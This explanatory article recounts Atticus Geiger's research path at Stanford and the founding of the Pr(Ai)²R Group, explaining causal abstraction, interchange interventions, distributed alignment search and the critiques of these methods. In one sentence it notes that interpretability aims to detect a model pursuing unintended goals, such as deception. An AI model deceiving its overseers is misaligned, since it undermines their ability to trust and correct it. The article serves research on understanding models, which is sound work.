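# The Pr(Ai)²R Group: its founding, its aims and Atticus Geiger's path from Stanford

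## Stanford, 2015 to 2021: from testing language models to causal abstraction

The Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R Group, is a small remote nonprofit that works on mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The "alignment" in its name refers to the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Atticus Geiger started the group in October 2023, two months before he finished his doctorate in linguistics at Stanford University.

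A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, called neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these connections until the outputs match a set of examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A high test score shows that the network answers correctly on inputs like those in the test, but not how it does so. For example, one program might add two numbers while another looks up their sum in a table, and the two will agree until someone enters a number that isn't in the table. Geiger's early research dealt with this problem, first by building harder tests of the answers and, by 2021, by running experiments on the computation inside the network.

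### Natural language inference and the honors thesis

According to his CV, Geiger studied at Stanford from September 2015 to June 2019, earning a master's in computer science and a bachelor's in Symbolic Systems, a programme that combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. In the summer of 2017 he was a research intern with the linguists Lauri Karttunen and Ignacio Cases, working on a data set for natural language inference, the task on which he based his next several papers.

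In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) gives the premise "The three children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers". The premise entails the hypothesis because flowers are plants. If both sentences drop "not", the premise no longer entails the hypothesis, because children who hold plants may be holding ferns.

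Natural logic is a way of working out such answers directly from the sentences. It pairs up their words, identifies how the words in each pair are related ("flowers" is narrower than "plants") and uses the grammar to determine how that relation affects the whole sentence, since words such as "not" and "every" can reverse or cancel it. Stanford researchers had already used natural logic to test neural networks. The Stanford NLP Group's *Natural Logic in NLP* describes such experiments on artificial data, followed by the Stanford NLI corpus, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Geiger obtained a grant for his own natural logic project in the summer of 2018, and the project led to his 2019 honors thesis, *Can Natural Language Inference Models Perform Natural Logic Reasoning?* The linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard advised the thesis, which won Stanford's Firestone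 Medal.

*Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, a 2018 manuscript by Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, shows that a network can score well with a faulty method. The researchers wrote a small grammar that generates sentences with two quantifiers, such as "every wild baker sells some rock", and used a theorem prover to label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. After training on 500,000 pairs, a network that read each sentence word by word scored 95.6% on new pairs, but only 26.9% on pairs that were neutral because their nouns, verbs or modifiers differed. It had learned to track quantifiers, negation and whether an adjective or adverb was present, but it lost track of which particular words filled the other positions. Such a network would treat "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" as entailing "every wild baker sells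 some rock".

However, a failure of this kind could mean either that the network could not learn the rule or that its training examples never settled what the rule was. To address this problem, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formally defined a fair test in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They described a task as a tree of small functions, each of which passes its result to the function above it, and imagined a simple learner that memorizes each function's output for every input it receives in training. A training set is fair if this learner then performs the whole task perfectly. In effect, training must show each function every input it could receive.

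Their smallest example has eight logical formulas. In each, one truth value implies either another truth value or the negation of one. Four of the formulas make a fair training set because they include all four combinations of true and false as inputs to "implies" and both truth values as inputs to "not". The other four can serve as the test.

The researchers applied the same reasoning to sentences with multiple quantifiers to build the MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference) data set. In its hardest version, the training set is the smallest that still counts as fair. They trained every network on the correct relations between the intermediate phrases, because the definition of fairness requires the learner to see them. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing among three balanced labels. Two networks that processed premise and hypothesis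 together along a tree fixed in advance averaged 80% and 90%.

Geiger and his co-authors blamed the networks' architecture. Three of the standard networks compressed each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the two, and doubling the length of that list made almost no difference. The tree networks' scores show that a neural network could do the task. They left open whether a general-purpose network could, because the tree networks came with the pairing of words built in.

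Facebook AI funded a continuation just before Geiger began his doctorate in September 2019. *Accelerating NLP through research awards and more* (Facebook AI, 2019), dated 27 August, lists "Fair adversarial tasks for natural language understanding" among the 11 winners chosen from 115 proposals. The announcement names only Potts, but Geiger's CV lists Geiger as principal investigator and Potts as co-principal investigator for 2019 to 2020.

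### From answers to internal states

The 2020 paper with Kyle Richardson of the Allen Institute for AI and Potts still began with a behavioural test. Its data set, MoNLI, has 2,678 sentence pairs like the one about plants and flowers, 1,202 of them with "not". BERT, a language model from Google, was trained on the Stanford corpus and then scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it. A score so far below chance means that BERT was consistently answering as though "not" were absent. The researchers traced the fault to the training data, where only 38 examples had negation in both sentences. After further training on negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on negated pairs built from nouns that had not appeared under negation in its training.

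Geiger and colleagues considered even this result weak evidence about BERT's method, because success on such a test has no formal link to any particular internal structure. So they wrote the method they had in mind as a short algorithm. It finds the relation between the two substituted words, such as "plants" and "flowers", stores it in a variable, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. They wanted to know whether BERT also stored that relation somewhere and used it.

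A common tool for such questions was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal values. Probes recovered the word relation from nearly every place the researchers tried, which showed that the information was present but could not show that BERT used it. BERT represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers, at each of 12 successive layers. To test whether BERT used the information, the researchers ran it on one sentence pair, replaced one vector with the vector from the same place in a run on another pair, and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They called this swap an interchange intervention.

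After random trials, the researchers picked the most promising of 36 candidate places, the third layer above the substituted word in the hypothesis. They ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. The match was imperfect across the whole data set, but they found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been below one hundred-millionth. The largest group covers less than 4% of the data. The researchers pointed out that a quick search at a single place could easily have missed larger groups, and they described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

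### Definitions and a worked example

The grounding came from theories of causation. A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The 2020 paper credits Icard with the insight, from a 2017 article, that one can read an algorithm as a causal model. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables. An *intervention* sets a variable, or a group of neurons, to a chosen value instead of the one its rule would give, and the rest of the computation then runs as usual.

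To compare a simple causal model with a network, a researcher needs a *mapping*, a hypothesis about which part of the network stores which variable of the simple model. Papers in this field often call the mapping an "alignment", a usage unrelated to AI alignment. The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a faithful simplification of it, when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as an equation. Let L be the network, H the simple model, and τ the translation from neuron values into the variables of H. Then for every input x and every intervention i on the network,

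$$\tau(L_{i}(x)) = H_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

The left side intervenes on the network and translates the outcome. The right side translates the input and the intervention, then runs the simple model. An *interchange intervention* tests the condition using values that the network produces. It replaces an internal value computed on one input, the base, with the value that the same part takes on another input, the source. Many later papers call this activation patching.

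*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues that brought these ideas together, illustrates the procedure with addition. Suppose a network correctly adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z. The mapping assigns S to the group of neurons that supposedly holds it.

1. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input. The simple model computes S = 3 and returns 6.
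2. Take (4, 5, 6) as the source input. Here S = 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run the simple model on the base again, but set S to 9. It returns 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base, but give the mapped neurons the values that they had on the source.

The network passes this trial if it also returns 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, so the neurons do not influence the answer for this pair. An output of 15 would suggest that they carry the total of all three numbers.

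The same paper uses a small network to show why a probe would not be an adequate substitute. One of the network's internal values equals x + y, so a probe can read off the sum without error. But the output depends on a different value, which holds the total of all three digits, so swapping the first value leaves the output at 6.

One success proves little, and three digits from 0 to 9 allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such trials in which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. For n possible inputs,

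$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\left[\,H(b,s) = L(b,s)\,\right]$$

where H(b, s) and L(b, s) are the outputs of the simple model and the network on base b after the swap from source s, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With large input spaces researchers estimate the figure from a random sample of pairs.

The measure can expose a flaw in a network that answers every input correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that receives two truth values and must return "true" only if both are true. It gets all four possible inputs right. The hypothesis is that each of two neurons stores one of the inputs. One trial runs the network on (false, true), the base, but sets the first neuron to the value it takes on (true, false), the source. The same swap in the simple model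 gives it two "true" values, so it returns "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.50 from the base, which is below its threshold of 1, so it returns "false". Six of the 32 possible trials fail in this way, so accuracy is 81.25%. Each neuron also carries a trace of the other input, which ordinary runs don't reveal.

### *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*

Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts published their 2021 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Geiger had been working on the subject since at least spring 2020, when, according to his CV, he gave a guest lecture on causal abstraction in a Stanford logic seminar. The paper takes its version of abstraction from earlier work by the computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Its contribution was a procedure for applying the theory to trained networks.

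The two advisers' published work gives some idea of what they brought. Potts had helped create the Stanford NLI corpus and studied whether neural networks can learn logical relations between sentences. He co-wrote every paper by Geiger described here. Icard had published on monotonicity, the part of natural logic that explains why "not" reverses an entailment, and on programs as causal models. He appears in the acknowledgments of the 2019 paper, for discussions, and was a co-author by 2021. These documents don't show who first proposed joining the swaps to the theory of abstraction.

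For their case study the four returned to the hardest version of MQNLI. BERT scored 88.5% on the test set, against 46.3% for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions. The 2019 paper had found high scores only in networks with the tree built in, leaving open whether a network without it could also score highly. BERT did, but without its prior training on ordinary text it scored only about 49%. Perhaps BERT had learned something like the tree on its own.

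To find out, Geiger and colleagues derived a series of simple causal models from the natural logic procedure behind the data set. Each model has one intermediate variable, the relation between one pair of matching words or phrases. For each variable, they tried dozens of places in BERT. At every place, they ran swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly.

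They reported the main results as the sizes of subsets of the data on which the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. To find these subsets, they treated each example as a point and joined two points if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted output. A subset qualifies if every point in it is joined to every other. The researchers looked for the largest such subset that included at least one swap that should change the answer. Without that requirement, a part of the network that does nothing would pass on any subset where no swap should change the answer. The table gives some of the results as shares of the 1,000 examples.

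| Relation stored by the intermediate variable | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best result came from BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the premise's object phrase. On 383 of the 1,000 examples, the vector there behaved as a record of the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Probes had detected the same information at almost every location tested, but the swaps identified only a few where the model used it.

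The comparison with the BiLSTM is persuasive because the BiLSTM fails the task and shows almost none of the structure, while BERT succeeds and shows a good deal of it. The evidence for this exact variable is weaker. When the researchers changed the hypothesis by adding or removing a word, every alternative did worse, but one that added the premise's subject noun still reached 37.2%. The explanation also covers only the subset. The paper offers no equally firm account of the other 617 examples, all of which BERT also answered correctly. An average accuracy would not have shown where the explanation holds, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) has since returned to the search for such subsets.

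The most serious limit was in mapping variables to parts of the network. Researchers had to propose where a variable might be represented and then test the candidates one at a time. A full search of BERT was intractable, so they considered only locations above the relevant words and two special marker positions. A negative result could therefore mean that the structure was absent or that they hadn't looked in the right place. They also swapped whole vectors, assuming each variable had its own group of neurons, although a network may spread several variables across the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues later gave both problems as their reasons for learning the mapping automatically.

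Companies also funded the work. The 2021 paper acknowledges grants from Facebook and Google. The Facebook money is probably the 2019 award, though the paper does not identify it. Amazon Science lists a fall 2021 Amazon Research Award to Potts for "Causal abstractions of neural networks: Towards more explainable models and generalization guarantees". The paper had first appeared that June, so the Amazon award most likely funded later work.

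## Stanford, 2021 to 2023: training with interventions, learned mappings and the dissertation

Researchers could use the procedure in the 2021 paper to test whether a trained network matched a simple causal model, but they had to propose every mapping between the two by hand. Over the next two years, Geiger and his Stanford colleagues added two methods. Interchange intervention training trains a network to match a chosen causal model, and distributed alignment search learns the mapping for an already trained network. Geiger's dissertation covers both uses of interventions. Critics have since questioned what a learned mapping proves.

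### Interchange intervention training

A swap between two runs of a network can serve as a training example as well as a test. Geiger and colleagues developed this idea in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which appeared in December 2021 and at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. The researcher chooses a simple causal model and a mapping, and both stay fixed. Each training step then has four parts:

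1. Pick a base input and a source input.
2. Run the simple model on the base, but set one variable to the value it takes on the source. The output becomes the correct answer for this step.
3. Run the network on the base, but give the mapped neurons the values they take on the source.
4. Measure the error in the network's output and adjust the connections slightly to reduce it.

With H for the simple model and L for the network, as before, and θ for the strengths of the network's connections, training tries to minimize

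$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(H(b,s),\; L_{\theta}(b,s)\big)$$

If this total reaches zero, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. But the total can stay above zero even when every swap gives the right answer. For example, the tiny network for "both inputs are true" at first passed only 81.25% of the swaps. One training step on a failing trial raised the sum of its two neurons from 0.95 to about 1.08 and lowered the threshold from 1 to about 0.95. The network then passed every swap, although the total was still above zero.

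The researchers also tried the method on larger networks, with test examples that differed systematically from the training examples. In a task with four handwritten digits in a square, the top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training set left out certain digits at each position, and the test consisted of the missing cases. In a navigation task, a network received a command and a grid and had to output the moves leading to an object. The table gives the percentage of test examples answered correctly. "Multi-task" means the network was trained to make each variable readable from its assigned neurons, without any swaps.

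| Test | Ordinary training | Multi-task | Interchange intervention training | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in new positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| Navigation, new colour combinations | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Navigation, new size combinations | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Navigation, new directions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Navigation, new lengths | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

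The jump from 0% to 93.9% on the digits depended on treating all four positions as holding the same kind of value, so that a digit could also move from one position to another during a swap. Without swaps between positions, the score was 0.1%. Cutting up the training images and exchanging their quarters, with no swaps inside the network, gave 90.9%.

The language task gives better evidence that the method changes how a network works. Geiger and colleagues returned to MQNLI, the 2019 data set of sentences with several quantifiers, and trained BERT to store the relation between two verb phrases. When they assigned this variable to layer 6 or higher, BERT's accuracy on the task and its interchange intervention accuracy both came close to 100%. When they instead exchanged phrases between training sentences, BERT also answered perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy stayed very low,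 which shows that it lacked the intended structure.

Other researchers can run the method with *pyvene* (2024), a software library that Wu, Geiger and colleagues wrote for intervening on neural networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to predicting blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes.

### Distributed alignment search

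In interchange intervention training, the researcher chooses where the network should store each variable, and the training pushes the network to store it there. Not every choice works; in the digits task, each variable had to be assigned to the neurons directly above its own image. In a network that is already trained, the researcher has to find each variable, which may share all its neurons with other variables. In March 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for variables in *directions*, or weighted combinations of neurons.

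Suppose a network has two neurons and stores a variable in their sum. The neurons have the values (3, 1) on the base input, which sum to 4, and (1, 5) on the source input, which sum to 6. Replacing only the first neuron's base value with its source value gives (1, 1), with a sum of 2, and replacing only the second gives (3, 5), with a sum of 8. Neither replacement transfers the source's sum of 6. Replacing both values would transfer it, but would also overwrite everything else the base run stored in those neurons.

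DAS solves this by changing the coordinates:

1. **Rotate.** Turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate measures the sum and the other the difference between the neurons. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the base has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source has a sum of 6 and a difference of −4.
2. **Swap.** Replace the base's sum with the source's and keep the base's difference. The new coordinates are 6 and 2.
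3. **Rotate back.** The two neurons with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2 are (4, 2).

The network then continues its computation from (4, 2). In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS starts with an arbitrary one, performs many swaps and compares the outputs with the simple model's predictions. It then improves the rotation by gradient descent, making repeated small adjustments to reduce the error. DAS uses the same error measure as interchange intervention training, but it keeps the network fixed and changes only the rotation.

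Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task from research on children and animals. The network takes two pairs of objects and must output true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural method is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. In the first layer of a small network, DAS found a mapping for this method with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The best mapping to separate groups of neurons reached 73%. A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, no better than chance. These figures are the best of three attempts, measured on the same data that DAS learned from.

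On MoNLI, the 2020 data set about plants and flowers, DAS again reached 100%, with one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two substituted words. The researchers then found that they could split the second variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT had apparently stored both words but not yet computed their relation. So even a perfect score can leave the meaning of a variable uncertain. The pairs task did not have this problem, because the stored result did not split into the individual objects.

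A final check used untrained networks with random weights. DAS did no better than chance on small networks, but its accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough random units to search, DAS could find directions that happened to steer the output.

### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca model

In DAS, the researcher still has to decide how many directions each variable occupies. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. They used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had been tuned to follow instructions.

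The task was to say "yes" if a price fell between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. For example, with limits of $1.30 and $8.55, the answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four simple models that each solve the task perfectly.

| What the simple model stores | Best accuracy of swaps | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
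| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Both limits together, as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The two models with yes-or-no checks fit much better than the others. They are compatible, since one is the other with a variable left out. The accuracy can exceed Alpaca's own 85% because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

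The rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it might have fitted accidents of the training data. To test this, the researchers learned a mapping with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 94% on the old limits and 95% on the new ones. The mapping for both checks was still 83% accurate when they put irrelevant text before the question, and when they changed the answers to "True" and "False". Mappings learned on a model of the same size with random connections reached up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% in every transfer test.

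This is good evidence that Alpaca uses checks against the limits in this task. It does not rule out other, untested descriptions, and Wu and colleagues noted that their method could miss variables stored in more complicated ways.

### The dissertation

Geiger's doctoral dissertation, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models* (2023), presents causal abstraction as the mathematical basis for explanations that people can understand and that accurately describe a network's inner workings. The title refers to two modes. In the analysis mode, researchers *uncover* structure by intervening on a trained network to see whether a simple causal model describes it, as in the 2021 paper and DAS. In the training mode, they *induce* structure by intervening during training, as in interchange intervention training. The case studies involve networks for reasoning about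 language, images or both.

Icard and Potts supervised the dissertation. The other committee members were Michael C. Frank and Noah Goodman. Frank had co-written a study with Geiger on how networks learn relations such as "same" and "different", and Goodman was a co-author of the papers on both methods.

### The "interpretability illusion"

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap along a learned direction can have the predicted effect even when the network does not normally use that direction. They illustrated the problem with a network of three neurons, here called A, B and C. On input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2B + C, which equals x. Only C carries the signal from input to output, because A varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and B could affect the output but is always 0.

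With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the neurons A, B and C have the values (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source. Swapping the sum of A and B, as in the example with two neurons, raises their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the neurons become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as swapping C would give. But C has not changed, and the swap worked by giving B a value that it never has on a real input.

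Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that one component of layer 8 contributed very little to this choice. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that component, and intervening on it cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, while replacing the whole component slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a component cannot affect later computation, so the researchers expected the problem to be common.

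They did not reject DAS altogether. In the running total that passes from layer to layer, DAS found a direction that changed the answer in 75% of swaps, and in 63% when the direction's inert part was removed.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agreed that such directions would be common but objected to calling them illusions. They saw them as facts about how networks represent information. They also tried to show that the critics' test would reject C, the obviously correct answer in the small network. Removing C's inert part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculated that a swap along that direction would raise the output to only 1.8 instead of 5.

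That calculation appears to be wrong. The formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and C passes. But the sum of A and B also passes, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves described its distinctions as artificial.

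The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. Swaps along the disputed direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues considered a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that this measure is too strict, because several components send the same signal, so one of them can weaken a preference considerably without reversing it.

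Both sides accept that a swap can act through neurons that have no such role in an ordinary run, but they disagree about whether that makes an explanation false. For anyone using DAS, a successful swap at one location is therefore not enough, and replacing the whole component is a useful further check. Geiger seems to have found the criticism worth pursuing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites him as a co-author of the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024.

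### Mappings without limits

Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection. DAS uses only rotations, so it finds a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require. They proved that if mappings can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some internal state.

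Roughly, such a mapping can work like a lookup table. The internal state shows which input the network received, so the mapping can store the algorithm's answer for every possible swap, along with a state that makes the network output that answer. The algorithm then matches the network perfectly, but only because the mapping already contains the answers.

Their experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. They repeated the test with two pairs of objects, using a small neural network instead of a rotation as the mapping. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, whereas with rotations it had dropped sharply in the deeper ones. It exceeded 80% even when the network being tested had random connections. On the task with Mary and John, neural network mappings reached 100% accuracy for untrained language models, which cannot do the task at all. Rotations came close to 100%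 only once the language model was fully trained.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues learned the mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, the complex mappings failed. They concluded that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks store information, and that nobody has a principled way to choose one.

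Geiger, Harding and Icard answered this directly in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* in August 2025. They accept the theorem and compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that if any mapping between physical states and program steps is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program.

In part of their reply, they welcome the result. The proof provides a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of an algorithm, and on one influential view of causation, such control makes an explanation good. For a single, precisely defined task, they are inclined to say that the network really implements the algorithm. They add that the necessary mappings may be too hard to find in practice, but this fits only some of the evidence. Sutter and colleagues failed to find a mapping for one of their three algorithms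 in the task with pairs, yet they found perfect mappings for untrained language models.

The reply is more convincing on prediction. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they have not tried, and Geiger and colleagues agree that for this "not just any mapping from system to algorithm will do". The mapping has to match how the network handles new cases. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

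According to both papers, therefore, the bare definition cannot distinguish a network that uses an algorithm from one that merely gives the same answers. The theorem does not overturn the results for Alpaca, which relied on rotations and held up under new limits and new wording, but it makes those transfer tests a large part of the evidence. Geiger and colleagues leave open which mappings to allow, and suspect that the answer will differ between brains and artificial networks. Linear mappings may not always be enough even for artificial networks, since a 2024 study that Geiger co-wrote describes small networks that store sequences in a non-linear form.

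## October 2023: the group's founding, name, aims and money

Geiger started the group while he was still a doctoral student. According to a copy of his CV that was online by April 2024, he became its principal investigator, or lead scientist, in October 2023, and his doctorate ended that December. He writes there that he obtained a grant "to start a remote, non-profit research group". The grant came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

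The affiliations on his papers roughly match this date. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), dated 23 October 2023, lists Geiger under both Stanford and Pr(Ai)²R Group. So does *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which first came out in September, a month before the date in the CV. Geiger may already have been using the name, or the authors may have added it in a later revision. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues' reply to the critics of DAS listed Geiger under the group alone and the other six authors under Stanford.

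### The name

"Pr(Ai)²R" seems to abbreviate the group's full title, Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research, in the style of a formula. "Pr" is Practical and the last "R" is Research. Between them, A and I appear twice, once for "AI" and once for "Alignment and Interpretability", which would explain why the bracket is squared. The name may also be a mathematical joke, since Pr(A) is the usual notation for the probability of an event A. Geiger doesn't explain the name on his website or in his CV, so both explanations are inferred from the letters.

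The spelling of the group's name varies slightly. Geiger's website and papers use "Pr(Ai)²R", but a capital I and a small r also appear in print. The funders use the full name, as does the AI safety organisation FAR.AI on its speaker page, *Atticus Geiger*.

### Three statements of purpose

Geiger writes on his website that the group works on the theory behind interpretability to find "better methods for understanding and controlling artificial intelligence". In his CV, he adds that this theory draws on "causality and abstraction" and that the group also offers remote research internships to students in different countries.

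Open Philanthropy's grant page lists three purposes for the grant: interpretability research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship program. Only that page mentions the course materials. The mentorship program may be the internships under another name, although the page doesn't describe how it would work.

Geiger had already supervised undergraduates and graduate students at Stanford. He was also a secondary mentor on the sentiment paper, whose two lead authors wanted to know how language models represent positive and negative feeling. He suggested one of their data sets and one of their measures.

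The group's name includes AI alignment, but all three statements describe interpretability work. Interpretability is relevant to alignment because a developer who can read a model's internal computations might notice when the model pursues something other than what people intend. Tigges and colleagues describe detecting such behavior, for example deception, as the long-term goal of their research. Open Philanthropy likewise files the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

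### The scientific programme in December 2023

Geiger's short talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (2023) is the best early account of the group's aims. He gave it on 9 December at an AI alignment workshop at NeurIPS in New Orleans. He had already given a talk with the same title at MIT in May, so the programme is older than the group.

Geiger began by comparing neural networks with hurricanes and brains. Each has many small variables that affect one another, and researchers can understand it only by combining them into a few large variables that still describe the system accurately. He then offered three opinions he called "hot takes": causal abstraction can accommodate all of mechanistic interpretability, some popular methods will not find mechanisms, and the field needs benchmarks.

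The argument for the first is in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a long theoretical paper that was still being revised in 2025. The paper goes through the field's methods one at a time and describes the simple causal model that each implicitly tests. In an ablation, for example, a researcher disables part of a network and checks whether some ability disappears. The matching causal model has three variables: the input, the output, and a yes-or-no variable for whether the part is disabled.

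DAS can change the sum of two neurons and leave their difference as the network computed it. An ordinary intervention on single neurons can't do this, so Geiger and colleagues extend the theory with a broader operation, the "interventional", that builds each neuron's new rule out of the old one. They prove when a set of these operations behaves like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, such as the sum and the difference.

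The claim that everything fits is weaker than it sounds, because some methods fit only with a nearly empty causal model. Testing a network's answers counts as abstraction with a model that has only an input and an output. The model for ablation has no variable for the concept under study, so an ablation may show that a network uses the concept but not how, as the paper acknowledges.

Activation steering is a harder case. A researcher adds a fixed vector to a network's internal values to change its behaviour, which can push neurons to values that no real input produces. Someone could therefore control a network through neurons that play no part in its normal reasoning, like the idle neuron B in the example from Makelov and colleagues. Geiger and colleagues can describe steering in their framework, but they conclude that this kind of control is not an explanation. Steering can therefore serve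 the website's goal of controlling AI without serving its goal of understanding it.

Geiger also thought that probes, visualizations and some kinds of feature attribution, which scores parts of an input by their contribution to the answer, would not identify mechanisms. His objection to probes, that a network can contain information it does not use, goes back to his 2020 and 2021 papers. Huang and colleagues had just found a similar problem with GPT-4's written descriptions of what individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, respond to. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how GPT-2 XL used the concepts.

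The sentiment paper suggests that probes deserve a little more credit. Tigges and colleagues used several methods to find a direction for sentiment, training each on simple made-up film reviews. They then swapped the value along that direction between positive and negative texts and counted how often the model's verdict reversed. These are the best results across the layers of Pythia-1.4b, an open language model:

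| Method used to find the direction | Made-up reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Probe (logistic regression) | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The probe found something the model uses. DAS had an advantage on the made-up reviews because it learns from this kind of swap. The gap on real reviews is therefore better evidence for Geiger's view, since neither method had trained on them. The researchers still kept the simpler methods as a check because DAS might overfit or push the network into unnatural states.

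By the following autumn, Geiger saw a use for probes. In a second talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger, 2024), he separated three goals of interpretability: predicting what a model will do, controlling it and understanding it. Probes were the standard tool for prediction. For control, he thought researchers should first compare steering with prompting or retraining the model, and he had not yet seen a case where steering was clearly better. Only understanding required causal abstraction. Even there, when a listener asked whether it was a problem that most researchers tested their explanations informally, he answered that "using the full formalism is basically never necessary".

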